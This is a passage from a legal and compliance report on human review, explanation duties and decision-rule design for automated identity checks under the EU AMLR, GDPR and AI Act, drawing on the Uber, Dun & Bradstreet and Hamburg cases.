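| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects, based on contract or consent | Acceptance, refusal, ending the relationship, one-off transactions, changes in due diligence |
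| What it is for | Protecting the person affected | An accurate and appropriate decision |

A bank probably can't avoid point (b) by asking applicants to consent to an automated decision. Recital 150 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) accepts automated decision-making "as set out under Article 22" of the GDPR, but adds that the AMLR's own safeguards apply on top of other data-protection rules. A bank that relies on consent would therefore have to give the applicant a review on request as well as the intervention in point (b).

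### Which files need a person

The strictest reading is that an employee must take part in every decision on the list. The consultancy KPMG reads the AMLR this way, writing of "real human involvement in every decision". The wording supports this reading, because point (b) applies to "any" decision to enter or refuse a business relationship and describes an intervention that makes "such a decision" accurate.

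The main objection is that this would leave Article 76(5) with little to authorise. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, treats a decision as only partially automated if a person has genuinely reviewed it. If a person did so in every case, banks would need no permission for automated decisions, yet it is plain from recital 150 that they are expected to make some. But the permission would still be useful for decisions that are not on the list and can have significant effects, such as holding back a customer's salary payment.

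A more lenient reading requires a person only for refusals and doubtful cases. Meelo's *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells risk scores, recommends approving clean files automatically and sending ambiguous ones to an analyst. It would allow automatic blocking only where the law directly requires it, such as after a confirmed match on a sanctions list. The post is about the GDPR, where this arrangement makes sense because a refusal does more harm than an acceptance. The arrangement fits point (b) badly, because that point also covers acceptances and has no exception for sanctions matches.

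EU lawmakers have written a more lenient rule elsewhere, allowing software to approve people but not to refuse them. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes the regulation on ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa. Software issues the authorisation if a search of the databases finds nothing, and national officers handle every hit. The AMLR makes no such distinction between acceptances and refusals. Palmiotto also supports the literal reading of Article 22 GDPR, under which it covers acceptances too, because the parallel rule for law enforcement mentions "adverse" effects and Article 22 does not.

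Point (b) seems to require that a person actually intervene, because an intervention that never takes place can't ensure that a decision is accurate. A bank's best textual argument for a more lenient reading is that "subject to" means only that somebody can intervene, just as a judgment can be subject to appeal without anyone appealing. But point (c) already lets the customer challenge the decision, so point (b) would add little on that reading.

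On the most permissive reading, people would meet the requirement for human intervention by designing the system, setting its thresholds and checking a sample of its results. Helbing states that programming a system or helping to train it does not count as human intervention under the GDPR. Checking a sample shows how often the software is wrong, but it leaves the unsampled decisions without human intervention.

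The cost of these readings differs widely. In the invented example of 100,000 applicants, the software refused 4,840 people at the looser threshold. If an employee needs three minutes for a file, the workload is:

| What employees review | Files | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every application | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Every refusal | 4,840 | 242 |
| Every refusal, plus 10,000 changes in due diligence | 14,840 | 742 |
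| A random 2% of applications | 2,000 | 100 |
| Only refusals that applicants contest, if one in ten does | 484 | about 24 |

Five thousand hours is a year's work for about three full-time employees. At €40 an hour, that costs €2 per applicant, which a bank can probably afford. KPMG estimates that only 20–25% of staff time in the assessment stage goes on risk analysis or expert judgement, so automating the rest, such as data collection, could free the hours needed. The delay may be a bigger problem for banks, because someone who applies on a Sunday night would have to wait for an employee.

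The wording suggests that a person must be involved in every listed decision, though a supervisor might accept a lighter review of an acceptance that raised no concerns than of a refusal. Until AMLA or a court settles the point, a bank that automates acceptances takes a legal risk. It could reduce the delay caused by human review by having the software tell the applicant at once that the identity check has succeeded, and entering into the contract only after an employee has approved the file.

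If a person genuinely reviews refusals, the limits in Article 22(4) GDPR on automated decisions with biometric data also no longer apply to the bank, but Article 9 still does.

### What the Amsterdam court wanted to see

Between 2018 and 2020, Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, a case note by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out the process Uber described. Software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the decision. Their protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's signal. As described, this review was more thorough than many refused bank applicants get.

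The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's human review as meaningful in 2021 (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*). The drivers had not contested Uber's account of its process, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021).

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for three of the four. It found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who had advised the drivers' lawyer. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its Krakow staff had. Uber had also not explained how these employees had influenced the outcome. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, adds that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases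 in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before the deactivation. The court thought this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. It gave the interview more weight than a written protocol, perhaps because the employee had a chance to learn something that was not in the software's data.

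Uber said that it had robust processes, including meaningful human review, and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances. The rulings do have limited reach, since a Dutch appeal court's view of one company's evidence does not bind courts elsewhere. But the two courts considered the same process and reached different results largely because the appeal court expected Uber to prove that its employees had really reviewed the cases. A bank in the same position would have to produce its reviewers' training records, notes and overturned refusals.

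In the linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the lower court found in 2021 that Ola's earnings profiles and its system for detecting irregularities did not affect drivers significantly enough, but that its automatic penalties and deductions did. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the Court of Appeal went further. Its three rulings treated several processes at the two companies as automated decisions, including the calculation of fraud probability scores. The same reasoning could apply to an identity check in which a fraud score restricts a customer before an employee has seen the file, because a later review doesn't undo the effect the score has already had.

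The court also limited the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The limit gives firms another reason to claim that a human decided.

In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over later evidence of the same practice. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French authority CNIL, which helped with the investigation, says that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber has said that it will appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report on the Euronext website, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In the report, the company says that suspensions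 for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021.

If the decision stands, a bank cannot assume that a short automatic block is harmless just because an employee will look at the account later. The authority counted temporary suspensions because drivers lose income while suspended. A customer who cannot access their wages over a weekend is in a similar position.

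### Tests for a real review

Under European regulators' guidelines on Article 22 GDPR, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Palmiotto reports that national courts and authorities also look at reporting lines, chains of approval, staff training and internal policies. According to Levitina, the Spanish authority, the AEPD, also considers the reviewer's qualifications and diligence. Levitina objects that the GDPR makes firms accountable for providing a human reviewer but sets no quality requirements for that person's decisions.

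Meelo adds time as a condition, which is easy to measure. A bank that gives each analyst 400 refusals a day leaves just over a minute for each one in an eight-hour shift, whatever its policy on careful examination. Three minutes is enough to compare two portraits and read the reason code, but not to speak to the applicant. If one in ten of the 4,840 refusals led to a 15-minute call, the review would take another 121 hours, bringing the total to 363. The bank would then have the kind of evidence that helped Uber in the fourth driver's case.

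To review an identity check, the reviewer needs at least the images, the score and its threshold, the reason code and the record of earlier attempts. They also need a way to get new evidence, such as a second document or a video call. A reviewer whose screen offers only "confirm" and "skip" cannot change the decision.

The reviewer's employer also matters. Some verification providers have analysts who examine doubtful documents, and these analysts can be well trained and free to depart from the software. However, they decide whether a passport looks genuine. Point (b) concerns whether the bank should accept the customer, and Article 18 AMLR reserves that decision for the bank. If the bank automatically acts on the analyst's finding, a human has examined the evidence, but nobody has considered whether refusal is appropriate. The applicant may, for example, have another document that would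 solve the problem.

### Countries that already required an operator

Several member states made a human part of remote identity checks long before the AMLR.

- **France.** The cybersecurity agency ANSSI certifies remote verification providers under requirements it published in 2021. Software examines the document and the face, and a trained operator also examines them and gives the verdict.
- **Germany.** Circular 3/2017 from BaFin, the financial supervisor, governs video identification. A trained employee holds a live call with the applicant from premises with restricted access, and checks the security features while the applicant tilts the document.
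- **Spain.** Since 2017, the anti-money-laundering authority Sepblac has let firms record a video without an agent on the line, but a trained employee must review the recording afterwards.

These rules cover the examination of identity, while point (b) covers the decision about the customer. A French operator who confirms that a face matches a passport has not decided whether the bank should open an account, so a bank that uses a certified French provider may still need one of its own employees for that decision.

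The national rules will be hard to keep as duties on obliged entities after 10 July 2027. The European Union's lawmakers wrote in recital 2 that the old directive suffered from fragmented national rules, and they chose a directly applicable regulation to make the duties uniform. Where they wanted to allow stricter national law, they wrote that into the text, as in recital 161 on limits to cash payments. Recital 150 has no such passage for automated decisions. AMLA's draft standards also aim to harmonise due diligence across member states, according to the recitals published on Springlex, and the February conditions for remote checks did not require an operator.

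A government that wants to keep its human operators has one plausible argument, based on Article 9(4) GDPR, which lets member states add conditions for processing biometric data. A rule that a person must confirm every face match could count as such a condition. It is uncertain whether the rule would survive a legal challenge, because its main purpose would be to prevent fraud, which the AMLR already regulates.

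A French bank can still point to an existing certificate when showing its supervisor that its measures suit the risks, and providers may keep their operators because their clients need human intervention anyway. But a provider in another country could offer the same bank a fully automated check, which ETSI allows if the software reads the document's chip.

### How good are the reviewers?

Point (b) assumes that a human makes the decision more accurate. The evidence on comparing strangers' faces is discouraging. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp, Jenkins and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a similar task, and longer experience did not help, although some individuals were very accurate.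 The researchers concluded that employers should select people who are good at the task instead of relying on training.

Synthetic faces are even harder for people to identify. In Nightingale and Farid's *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), 315 people classified real and computer-generated portraits with 48.2% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. A second group of 219 people, who received training and feedback, reached 59%. A reviewer who watches a video has more information than these still images provided, but image generators have improved since 2022.

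Reviewers of an identity check usually know what the software concluded, and this affects their judgment too. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin had more than 300 volunteers rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some first saw a label saying that an earlier decision had found a match or no match. The label shifted their ratings toward that decision, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. They could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as they could without the label, but they needed less evidence to agree with it. A bank could have its reviewers record their own opinion before they see the software's verdict.

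Researchers in public administration call this problem automation bias. Biber explains it as people deferring too much to a system, either by ignoring contradictory information or by not looking for any. Biber also cites a study by Ben Green, who found that people are unable to perform the oversight that policies expect of them and proposed that institutions oversee the systems instead. This supports sampling and testing, but only in addition to the review in point (b), because nothing in the text lets a bank use them in place of that review.

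These findings affect which files a person should review. Of the 4,840 people the software refused, 2,940 are genuine, so about three in five refused files belong to someone wrongly refused. At 20 files an hour, an accurate reviewer could help roughly 12 of these people an hour. The 95,160 accepted applicants include only 100 impostors, or about one in 950. An employee checking those files would take about 48 hours on average to find each impostor, whose document and face had already fooled the software. Few people stay alert when doing such work.

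Reviewing the accepted files could reduce accuracy. If employees wrongly rejected 4% of the 95,060 genuine people the software had accepted, they would turn away about 3,800 people, more than the software refused by mistake.

Reviewing refusals also carries risk. If reviewers overturned refusals by comparing the two portraits and made mistakes at the same rate as the Australian officers, they would let in 266 of the 1,900 impostors the software had stopped, and the bank would admit 366 instead of 100. The real figure would depend on how many of those impostors had failed for other reasons, such as a forged document, and on how closely they resembled the portrait. Still, a bank should be wary of letting an employee overrule a failed face match by eye alone.

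People do better when they can add evidence or context that the software lacked. An employee can see that "Registry did not respond" is not evidence about the applicant, that a typed surname is a married name, or that the only clear fault is glare on the card. Biber notes that people can forgive trivial mistakes, such as a misspelt name or a wrong date on a form, which automated systems may not. When the portrait is worn or nine years old, an employee can ask for a driving licence or offer a branch appointment.

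For a clean acceptance, a second look at the face mainly provides accountability, because the bank can name an employee who approved the file and must answer for it. The employee's three minutes would be better spent checking whether the decision is appropriate, which point (b) also requires. They could check whether the stated purpose of the account makes sense for this customer and whether the software assigned the customer the right risk category.

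## What must a refused person be told?

A firm that lets software decide must describe the automated decision-making in its privacy notice before the check. After a refusal, the applicant can ask how the software reached its result. From 10 July 2027, the AMLR will also entitle a bank's applicants to an explanation of the decision itself. The right to contest a refusal has little value without this information, because an applicant who doesn't know which check failed has nothing specific to challenge.

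### Notice before the check

Article 13 GDPR covers data that a firm collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data from other sources. Most identity checks use both, because the passport and selfie come from the applicant and the rest comes from registers and fraud databases. If software alone will decide, the firm must disclose this, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the expected consequences for the person. Article 12 requires plain language, particularly in information for children, which matters for age checks.

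Firms must tell applicants more than the types of data they use. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes the Swedish data-protection authority's fine against the payments bank Klarna in March 2022. Klarna's notice named categories such as contact, identification and financial information, but applicants could not learn from it which combinations would lead to a refusal. The authority expected firms to disclose the circumstances that always lead to one.

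A bank can easily meet this standard for fixed rules by stating, for example, that it refuses expired documents and closes an application after three failed attempts. For a face match, the only circumstance that always leads to failure is a score below the threshold, and nobody can know the score in advance. The bank can still warn applicants that the software sometimes rejects genuine people, especially if the photo on their document is old or worn. Someone with a nine-year-old passport could then go straight to a branch.

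### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

Article 15(1)(h) GDPR lets a person request the same information about an automated decision afterwards. Lawyers long disagreed over whether this includes an explanation of the person's own case, because the GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

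A customer known as CK was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, D&B gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered D&B to explain more, and D&B challenged the order, claiming a trade secret. It lost in October 2019 but still told CK nothing new. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, so CK took the city to court.

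By then there were clear signs that D&B's account was wrong. The information it had sent CK showed very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended that D&B disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, D&B would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

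The Court of Justice held that CK could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would suffice, because a layperson could not easily understand either. A firm must explain its processing even when it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

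The words "actually applied" matter for identity checks. An EU bank might raise its face-match threshold after a warning of identity theft, as the UK guide allows, and the real owner of the identity might then fail the check. A general description of face matching would leave out the reason she failed, which is that the bank had raised the threshold. Other applicants with the same score would have passed.

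The Court also separated the explanation from access to the data. The general right of access lets a person check whether the data about them are correct, and it extends to data the firm has generated itself, such as CK's credit profile. It probably also covers the similarity score from a face match, so an applicant could request the score even if she had no right to an explanation.

A firm that wants to withhold information as a trade secret, as D&B did in CK's case, must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much the person receives. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires a decision in each case.

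A verification provider may well be able to claim its matching threshold as a trade secret. To qualify, the threshold must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have been reasonably protected. A provider that prints the threshold in every client's reports would need confidentiality terms in its contracts to meet the last condition. If the bank doesn't know the threshold, the authority can demand it from the provider under Article 58 GDPR.

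### Explanation when an employee took part

Under Article 76(5)(c) AMLR, the customer "may obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and may challenge it. This applies to decisions that result from automated processes or processes involving AI, and the provision does not contain the word "solely".

This matters because point (b) of the same paragraph requires meaningful human intervention. Once an employee has really made the decision, the bank can argue that Article 15(1)(h) GDPR no longer applies, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in the Uber and Ola cases. According to Mike, national courts still disagree on this. If the Amsterdam view prevailed and the GDPR were the only source of the right, a bank would owe applicants less information after adding the reviewer that the AMLR requires. Point (c) prevents this for obliged entities.

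Point (b) refers to a refusal to enter into a business relationship "with a customer", which makes sense only if "customer" includes applicants. This wording counts against a bank that might object that a refused applicant never became a "customer", since European Union lawmakers wrote "customers or prospective customers" in Article 76(2) but only "customer" in point (c).

Under point (c), the bank has to explain its decision, so describing how the software works will not be enough. If an employee compared the pictures and agreed with the software, the explanation should include her conclusion. Article 76 sets no deadline and names no body to hear the challenge. The GDPR normally gives a firm one month to answer an access request, so a sensible bank would answer both within that time.

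### The Hamburg fine

In 2025, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately meeting its duties to inform applicants and give them access when they asked why they had been refused credit cards. The company's software had rejected several people's applications despite their good credit standing, according to the commissioner's announcement, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025).

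The fine concerned the customers' rights after the automated refusals, and the announcement does not describe the refusals as unlawful. A firm with a valid ground for automated decisions can therefore still be fined if its answers to customers are poor. The company accepted the penalty, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process. Berlin's commissioner had earlier fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated refusal of a credit card, as IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* reports.

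Both cases were about credit, but genuine people who fail an identity check are in much the same position as the Hamburg applicants. They know the result is wrong and can't see how the firm reached it. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, said a firm whose software decides about people must be able to explain the main reasons in a way they can understand.

### One refusal, three answers

Amira, the applicant from the earlier example, scored 0.79 on the face match, and the threshold was 0.80. Suppose her passport passed every test, her selfie was rather dark, and the software refused her without human involvement.

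If the bank wrote only "Verification failed", Amira would not know whether the problem was her face, her passport, her address or a server. She might order a new passport that she doesn't need, or try again in the same dim kitchen.

The bank could pass on the provider's reason code, "Face mismatch". The applicant would then know which check had failed, but might think the bank was accusing her of using somebody else's passport. The code also doesn't show that her score missed the threshold by a hundredth, or that an employee could look at the pictures.

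A proper explanation would be only a little longer:

> We could not open your account because our software did not find your selfie similar enough to the photo in your passport. Your passport passed our other checks. The comparison used only these two pictures. Your result was just below the level we require, and the software recorded that your selfie was dark. A brighter selfie may give a different result. You can try again in the app or show your passport at a branch. If you think we are wrong, you can reply to this message and tell us why. An employee will compare the pictures and can change the decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

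To write this message, the bank needs the score, the threshold and the image-quality record from its provider. It must also be able to keep the promises in the message, since Amira can't try again if the app has already closed her session. After July 2027, an employee will have to take part before the bank refuses someone, so the message should then include that employee's conclusion and offer a review by someone else.

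This message is fairly safe to send even to an impostor, because it contains little that the applicant did not supply. A request for copies of the whole file is harder to handle, because the bank would have to confirm the person's identity, which it has just failed to do. If a thief used Amira's passport, the file contains her passport data and the thief's selfie. The bank could ask the person to collect the copies at a branch, where an employee can look at the original document.

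### What can be explained about a face score

Computer scientists have developed methods for explaining the output of complex models. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, tested some of these on legal experts, using an automated credit decision. One kind of explanation showed how much each input had contributed to the result, and another described a similar applicant who had received a different result. In nine questionnaires and six interviews, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study was small and does not show how refused customers would react.

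Credit decisions are also easier to explain, because their inputs have names. A person can understand that a short employment history lowered her score. A face-matching model uses unnamed numerical features, so the first method might show that feature 212 reduced the similarity. The second would produce a picture of a slightly different face, which would not help Amira but could help an impostor improve a mask.

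The bank can disclose which images it compared, how far the score was from the threshold, what the software recorded about image quality, and how often genuine people fail at that threshold. It cannot honestly claim that the dark selfie caused the failure, because the software recorded only that the selfie was dark and that the score was low. A second attempt in better light could show whether the light mattered, so the message to Amira says only that the result "may" change.

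Mike cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can interpret from the start. For face matching, the closest substitute is an employee who can point to the differences she sees. A refused person can contest her reasons more easily than a score, but those reasons may be wrong, as the mistakes of the passport officers in White's experiment show.

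### Explanations that help fraudsters

A forger who learns exactly which security feature failed can fix it in the next attempt. An impostor who receives a precise score after each attempt can change a mask or synthetic video slightly and see whether the score rises. ETSI therefore lets providers tell applicants only that the process failed, but a technical standard cannot remove rights under the GDPR.

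The GDPR has no general exception that lets a firm withhold an explanation whenever it fears fraud. Article 23 allows EU or national legislation to restrict the right to an explanation if necessary and proportionate. Without such legislation, the firm has to rely on the rights of others or on trade secrets. After Dun & Bradstreet, it must be ready to show the withheld details to an authority or court.

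In practice, the bank can decide how much detail to give by asking what a genuine applicant could do with it:

| What failed | Use to a genuine applicant | Use to a fraudster | What the bank could disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document expired | Can present another one | None | The full reason |
| Typed name differs from the passport | Can correct it | Very little | The full reason |
| Face score just too low | Can retake the selfie or ask for a review | An exact score helps to measure progress | A narrow miss; the figure on request, once the session is closed |
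| Hologram did not change when tilted | Can show the passport at a branch | Shows what to add to the forgery | Doubts about whether the document is genuine, without naming the feature |
| Many applications from one phone | Can explain that a family shares it | Suggests using another phone | Possible misuse of the device, without the limit |

Almost everything a genuine applicant needs to know is safe to disclose. Forgers benefit mostly from details of how the software tests a document, which do not help a genuine passport holder because she cannot change her document. But she does need to know that the bank doubts the document, or she might keep retaking her selfie.

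### Suspicion reports and the meaning of silence

Anti-money-laundering law sets a firmer limit on what a refused person may be told. The European Union's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024) forbids a firm and its employees to tell the customer, or any third person, that the firm has reported or will report the customer to the financial intelligence unit. They also may not reveal that the firm is assessing the customer's activities for such a report, or that an analysis for money laundering may take place. This ban on "tipping off" extends to agents, and since Article 18 treats outsourced service providers as part of the firm, the verification provider's help desk should observe it too.

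The European Union's lawmakers explain in recital 145 that disclosing a suspicion report could damage the reputation of people who may have done nothing wrong and could harm an investigation. Article 76(5)(c) therefore exempts these reports from the right to an explanation and challenge.

The exemption covers the report, but not every refusal connected with one. A failed identity check means the firm could not verify the applicant. Suspicion is a separate conclusion, which the firm may reach after considering whether to file a report, as Article 21 requires. If Amira's selfie fails and the bank also files a report, the bank must still explain the failed selfie to her. It should record "could not verify" separately from "suspected", so that an employee who answers Amira can see the first record without the second. Providers' labels can make the two easy to confuse, because "suspected" in a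 document report refers to possible forgery, not money laundering.

A bank that explains every refusal except those it has reported reveals which applicants it reported. Suppose it refuses 4,840 applicants and reports 40 of them. If it gives reasons to the other 4,800 and tells the 40 that it cannot comment, the 40 can work out that they were reported. If it gives all 4,840 an accurate explanation of the check they failed, none of them can tell from the wording whether they were reported.

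Other differences can be just as revealing:

- **Delay.** If ordinary complaints receive an answer within a day and suspected cases wait two weeks for the compliance department, applicants who compare notes can guess the reason. A common response time avoids this.
- **Reassurance.** The bank cannot tell innocent people that it has not reported them, because anyone who didn't receive this assurance would draw the obvious conclusion.
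- **Missing pages.** Article 77 requires the bank to keep its assessment of a suspicion even if it decides not to report. If the copy of Amira's file had a page marked "withheld", she could infer that an assessment existed. The copy should have the same sections for everyone.

The difficult case is when an applicant passes every identity check and the bank refuses them because of the suspicion itself. Giving a false reason would breach the duty to explain the principles actually applied, but giving the true one would breach Article 73. The bank could use a general sentence, such as "we decided not to open the account after our customer checks", for these refusals and some others. If 40 suspected applicants and 360 others received it, one in ten recipients would be a suspect. But to protect the secret, the bank would be giving the other 360 a worse explanation than the law entitles them to.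 The AMLR does not resolve this conflict.

Recital 157 gives the applicant an indirect remedy, which is to ask the data-protection authority to check whether the bank handled her data lawfully. The authority can then tell her that it has carried out the necessary checks and whether the processing was lawful, without revealing whether a report exists. She can also go to court.

### Does the AI Act add anything?

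The EU's AI Act adds no right to an explanation for a check that only confirms a claimed identity. DATUREX's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces Article 86, which gives people this right when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and relies on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III of the Act. The firm must then explain the role the system played and the main elements of its decision. Unlike Article 22 GDPR, Article 86 can apply even if an employee took the decision.

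Annex III of the EU AI Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), one-to-one comparison, such as matching a traveller's face with the portrait on a passport chip, falls outside the high-risk class. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, but the exclusion is in the Act itself.

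Products that do more than confirm an identity are less certain to escape:

- **Searches for repeat applicants.** A one-to-many search does not merely confirm a claim. But the Act defines remote identification as taking place without the person's "active involvement", and an applicant who takes a selfie is actively involved. The argument is weaker if the firm never told her about the search.
- **Emotion recognition.** Software that infers nervousness from an applicant's face or typing rhythm is on the high-risk list, even if the firm sells it as fraud detection.
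- **Combined systems.** The Commission would assess connected systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision on the list. A lender that feeds the identity result into its credit score could be affected, although Annex III exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit. The same applies to a public body that uses the result to assess a benefit claim, or to a delivery platform that uses it to decide which couriers to suspend. A separate identity check that doesn't feed into the assessment would stay outside.

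Even where Article 86 otherwise applies, Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Clyde & Co, concludes that Article 86 mainly helps people whose refusals fall outside Article 22 GDPR because a human took part. People applying to banks will be able to rely on Article 76(5)(c) AMLR when a human took part.

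The EU has postponed only part of the Act. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus is already law, unlike the proposal to amend the GDPR. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, and FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, notes that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. That right therefore seems to apply already, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not. Until December 2027, a firm can argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, and an affected person can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

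For an ordinary selfie check, the right to an explanation therefore depends on who refuses the person and how:

| The refusal | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AMLR Article 76(5)(c), from July 2027 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, software alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bank, employee with software | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Marketplace, software alone | Yes | No | No |
| Marketplace, employee with software | Disputed | No | No |

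A seller in the last row has the least protection. If the marketplace's employee really reviewed the case, she may be able to get the pictures and the score through the ordinary right of access, but she may have no right to learn why the employee refused her. If the employee only confirmed the software's result, the decision still counts as automated and the marketplace must explain it. She will probably have to complain to the data-protection authority to find out which of these happened.

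## How are these duties written into decision rules?

A bank can give a refused applicant real reasons only if its software was programmed to record them. Compliance staff and engineers have to turn each duty into instructions a computer can follow, and they often have to account for several laws at once. Nonnemann explains in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that the AMLR adds more specific requirements to the GDPR without creating a separate data-protection regime, so one rule about a selfie may have to satisfy both.

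Mistakes in writing these duties into decision rules will matter more from July 2027. Binding law will then set the conditions for remote sign-up, where financial firms previously followed guidelines, according to *Remote onboarding of new customers* on the Polish legal site In Principle. A firm had some room to depart from a guideline if it could explain why, but it has much less room to depart from a regulation.

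### From a sentence of law to a line of software

Each kind of duty needs a different mechanism:

| Kind of duty | Example | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Tell applicants about automated decisions before the check (Article 13 GDPR) | A block that keeps the camera closed until the notice has appeared |
| Threshold | Carry out due diligence on one-off transactions from €10,000 | A number and a comparison |
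| Routing rule | Try electronic identification before a document (draft CDD standards) | An order of steps |
| Prohibition | Do not reveal a suspicion report (Article 73 AMLR) | A message system that cannot read the report |
| Deadline | Finish a delayed verification within 60 days (Article 33 AMLR) | A clock, and an action for when it runs out |
| Record | Keep the reasons for a refusal (Article 21 AMLR) | A stored entry with a date and an author |

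Putting a duty in the wrong category can change its meaning. If an engineer treats "electronic identification first" as a precondition, the system will refuse everyone without an electronic identity, although the draft only sets an order of preference.

AMLA's *Consultation Paper on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) contains a duty that looks trivial to encode. Documents that a firm verifies remotely must be "valid and up-to-date". It takes seven steps to turn this into a working rule:

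1. Find the duty. It shares a sentence in Article 7(3)(e) with a duty to keep time-stamped copies, so a reader looking for one can miss the other.
2. Classify it. Validity is a precondition, and keeping copies is a record duty.
3. Choose the parameter. The software must compare the expiry date with some other date, and the draft does not specify which. If someone photographs a passport at 23:50 on its last day and an employee opens the file next morning, the document was valid at capture and expired at decision.
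4. Write the rule. For example: if the expiry date is earlier than the capture date, ask for another document.
5. Test it with documents that expired yesterday, expire today and expire tomorrow, and then with an unreadable date and a document that has no expiry date at all.
6. Log the two dates, the result and the version of the rule for each applicant.
7. Version it. Give the rule a start date and an end date, so that the bank can later find the one in force when a particular person applied.

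People often forget the last test in step 5. Some programs store an empty date as a default such as 1 January 1970, so the document appears to have expired decades ago. The draft accepts documents without an expiry date from refugees and stateless people, so this bug would cause the program to refuse the people for whom AMLA relaxed the conditions.

### Rule engines and provider verdicts

Banks usually keep such rules in a rule engine, a program that stores conditions and actions separately from the rest of the software. The sign-up app sends it the facts of a case, and the engine returns an action. Compliance staff can then raise a threshold without having the app rebuilt. However, Article 18 AMLR reserves the approval of internal procedures and controls for the firm. If a provider changes a default threshold in a routine update, it changes the bank's control without the bank's approval.

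A decision table is the most readable form for these rules. Each row holds conditions and an action. Under Decision Model and Notation, a standard from the Object Management Group, the author must also state what the engine does when several rows fit the same case, such as taking the first, applying all of them, or treating the overlap as an error. Without this setting, an expired passport that also shows signs of editing could lead to "send another document" or "refer to an employee", depending on how the programmer ordered the lines.

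The provider sends the facts in a verdict schema, a fixed format for its results. *GDPR Article 22*, a guide by the verification provider Didit, describes one. Each completed check returns separate lists for the document, the liveness test, the face match, list screening and the internet address, along with the warnings that caused a flag. A flagged session has the status "In Review". An employee can change this to "Approved", "Declined" or "Resubmitted", and can name the steps the applicant has to repeat. The system stores the employee's comment with their name. Published workflows cannot be altered, so a bank can look up the exact configuration that a past applicant went through. It needs this if it has to explain the principles it "actually applied".

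Didit advises its clients to make the reviewer's comment mandatory in their own process, so the bank has to enforce this itself. Didit's storage periods don't fit the AMLR well either. Clients can keep sessions for up to ten years. On the standard plans, they can read the audit logs for between 30 days and three years, with other periods by contract. The bank's duty to keep evidence can last for decades, so it needs its own copy of the record.

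### A decision table for opening an account

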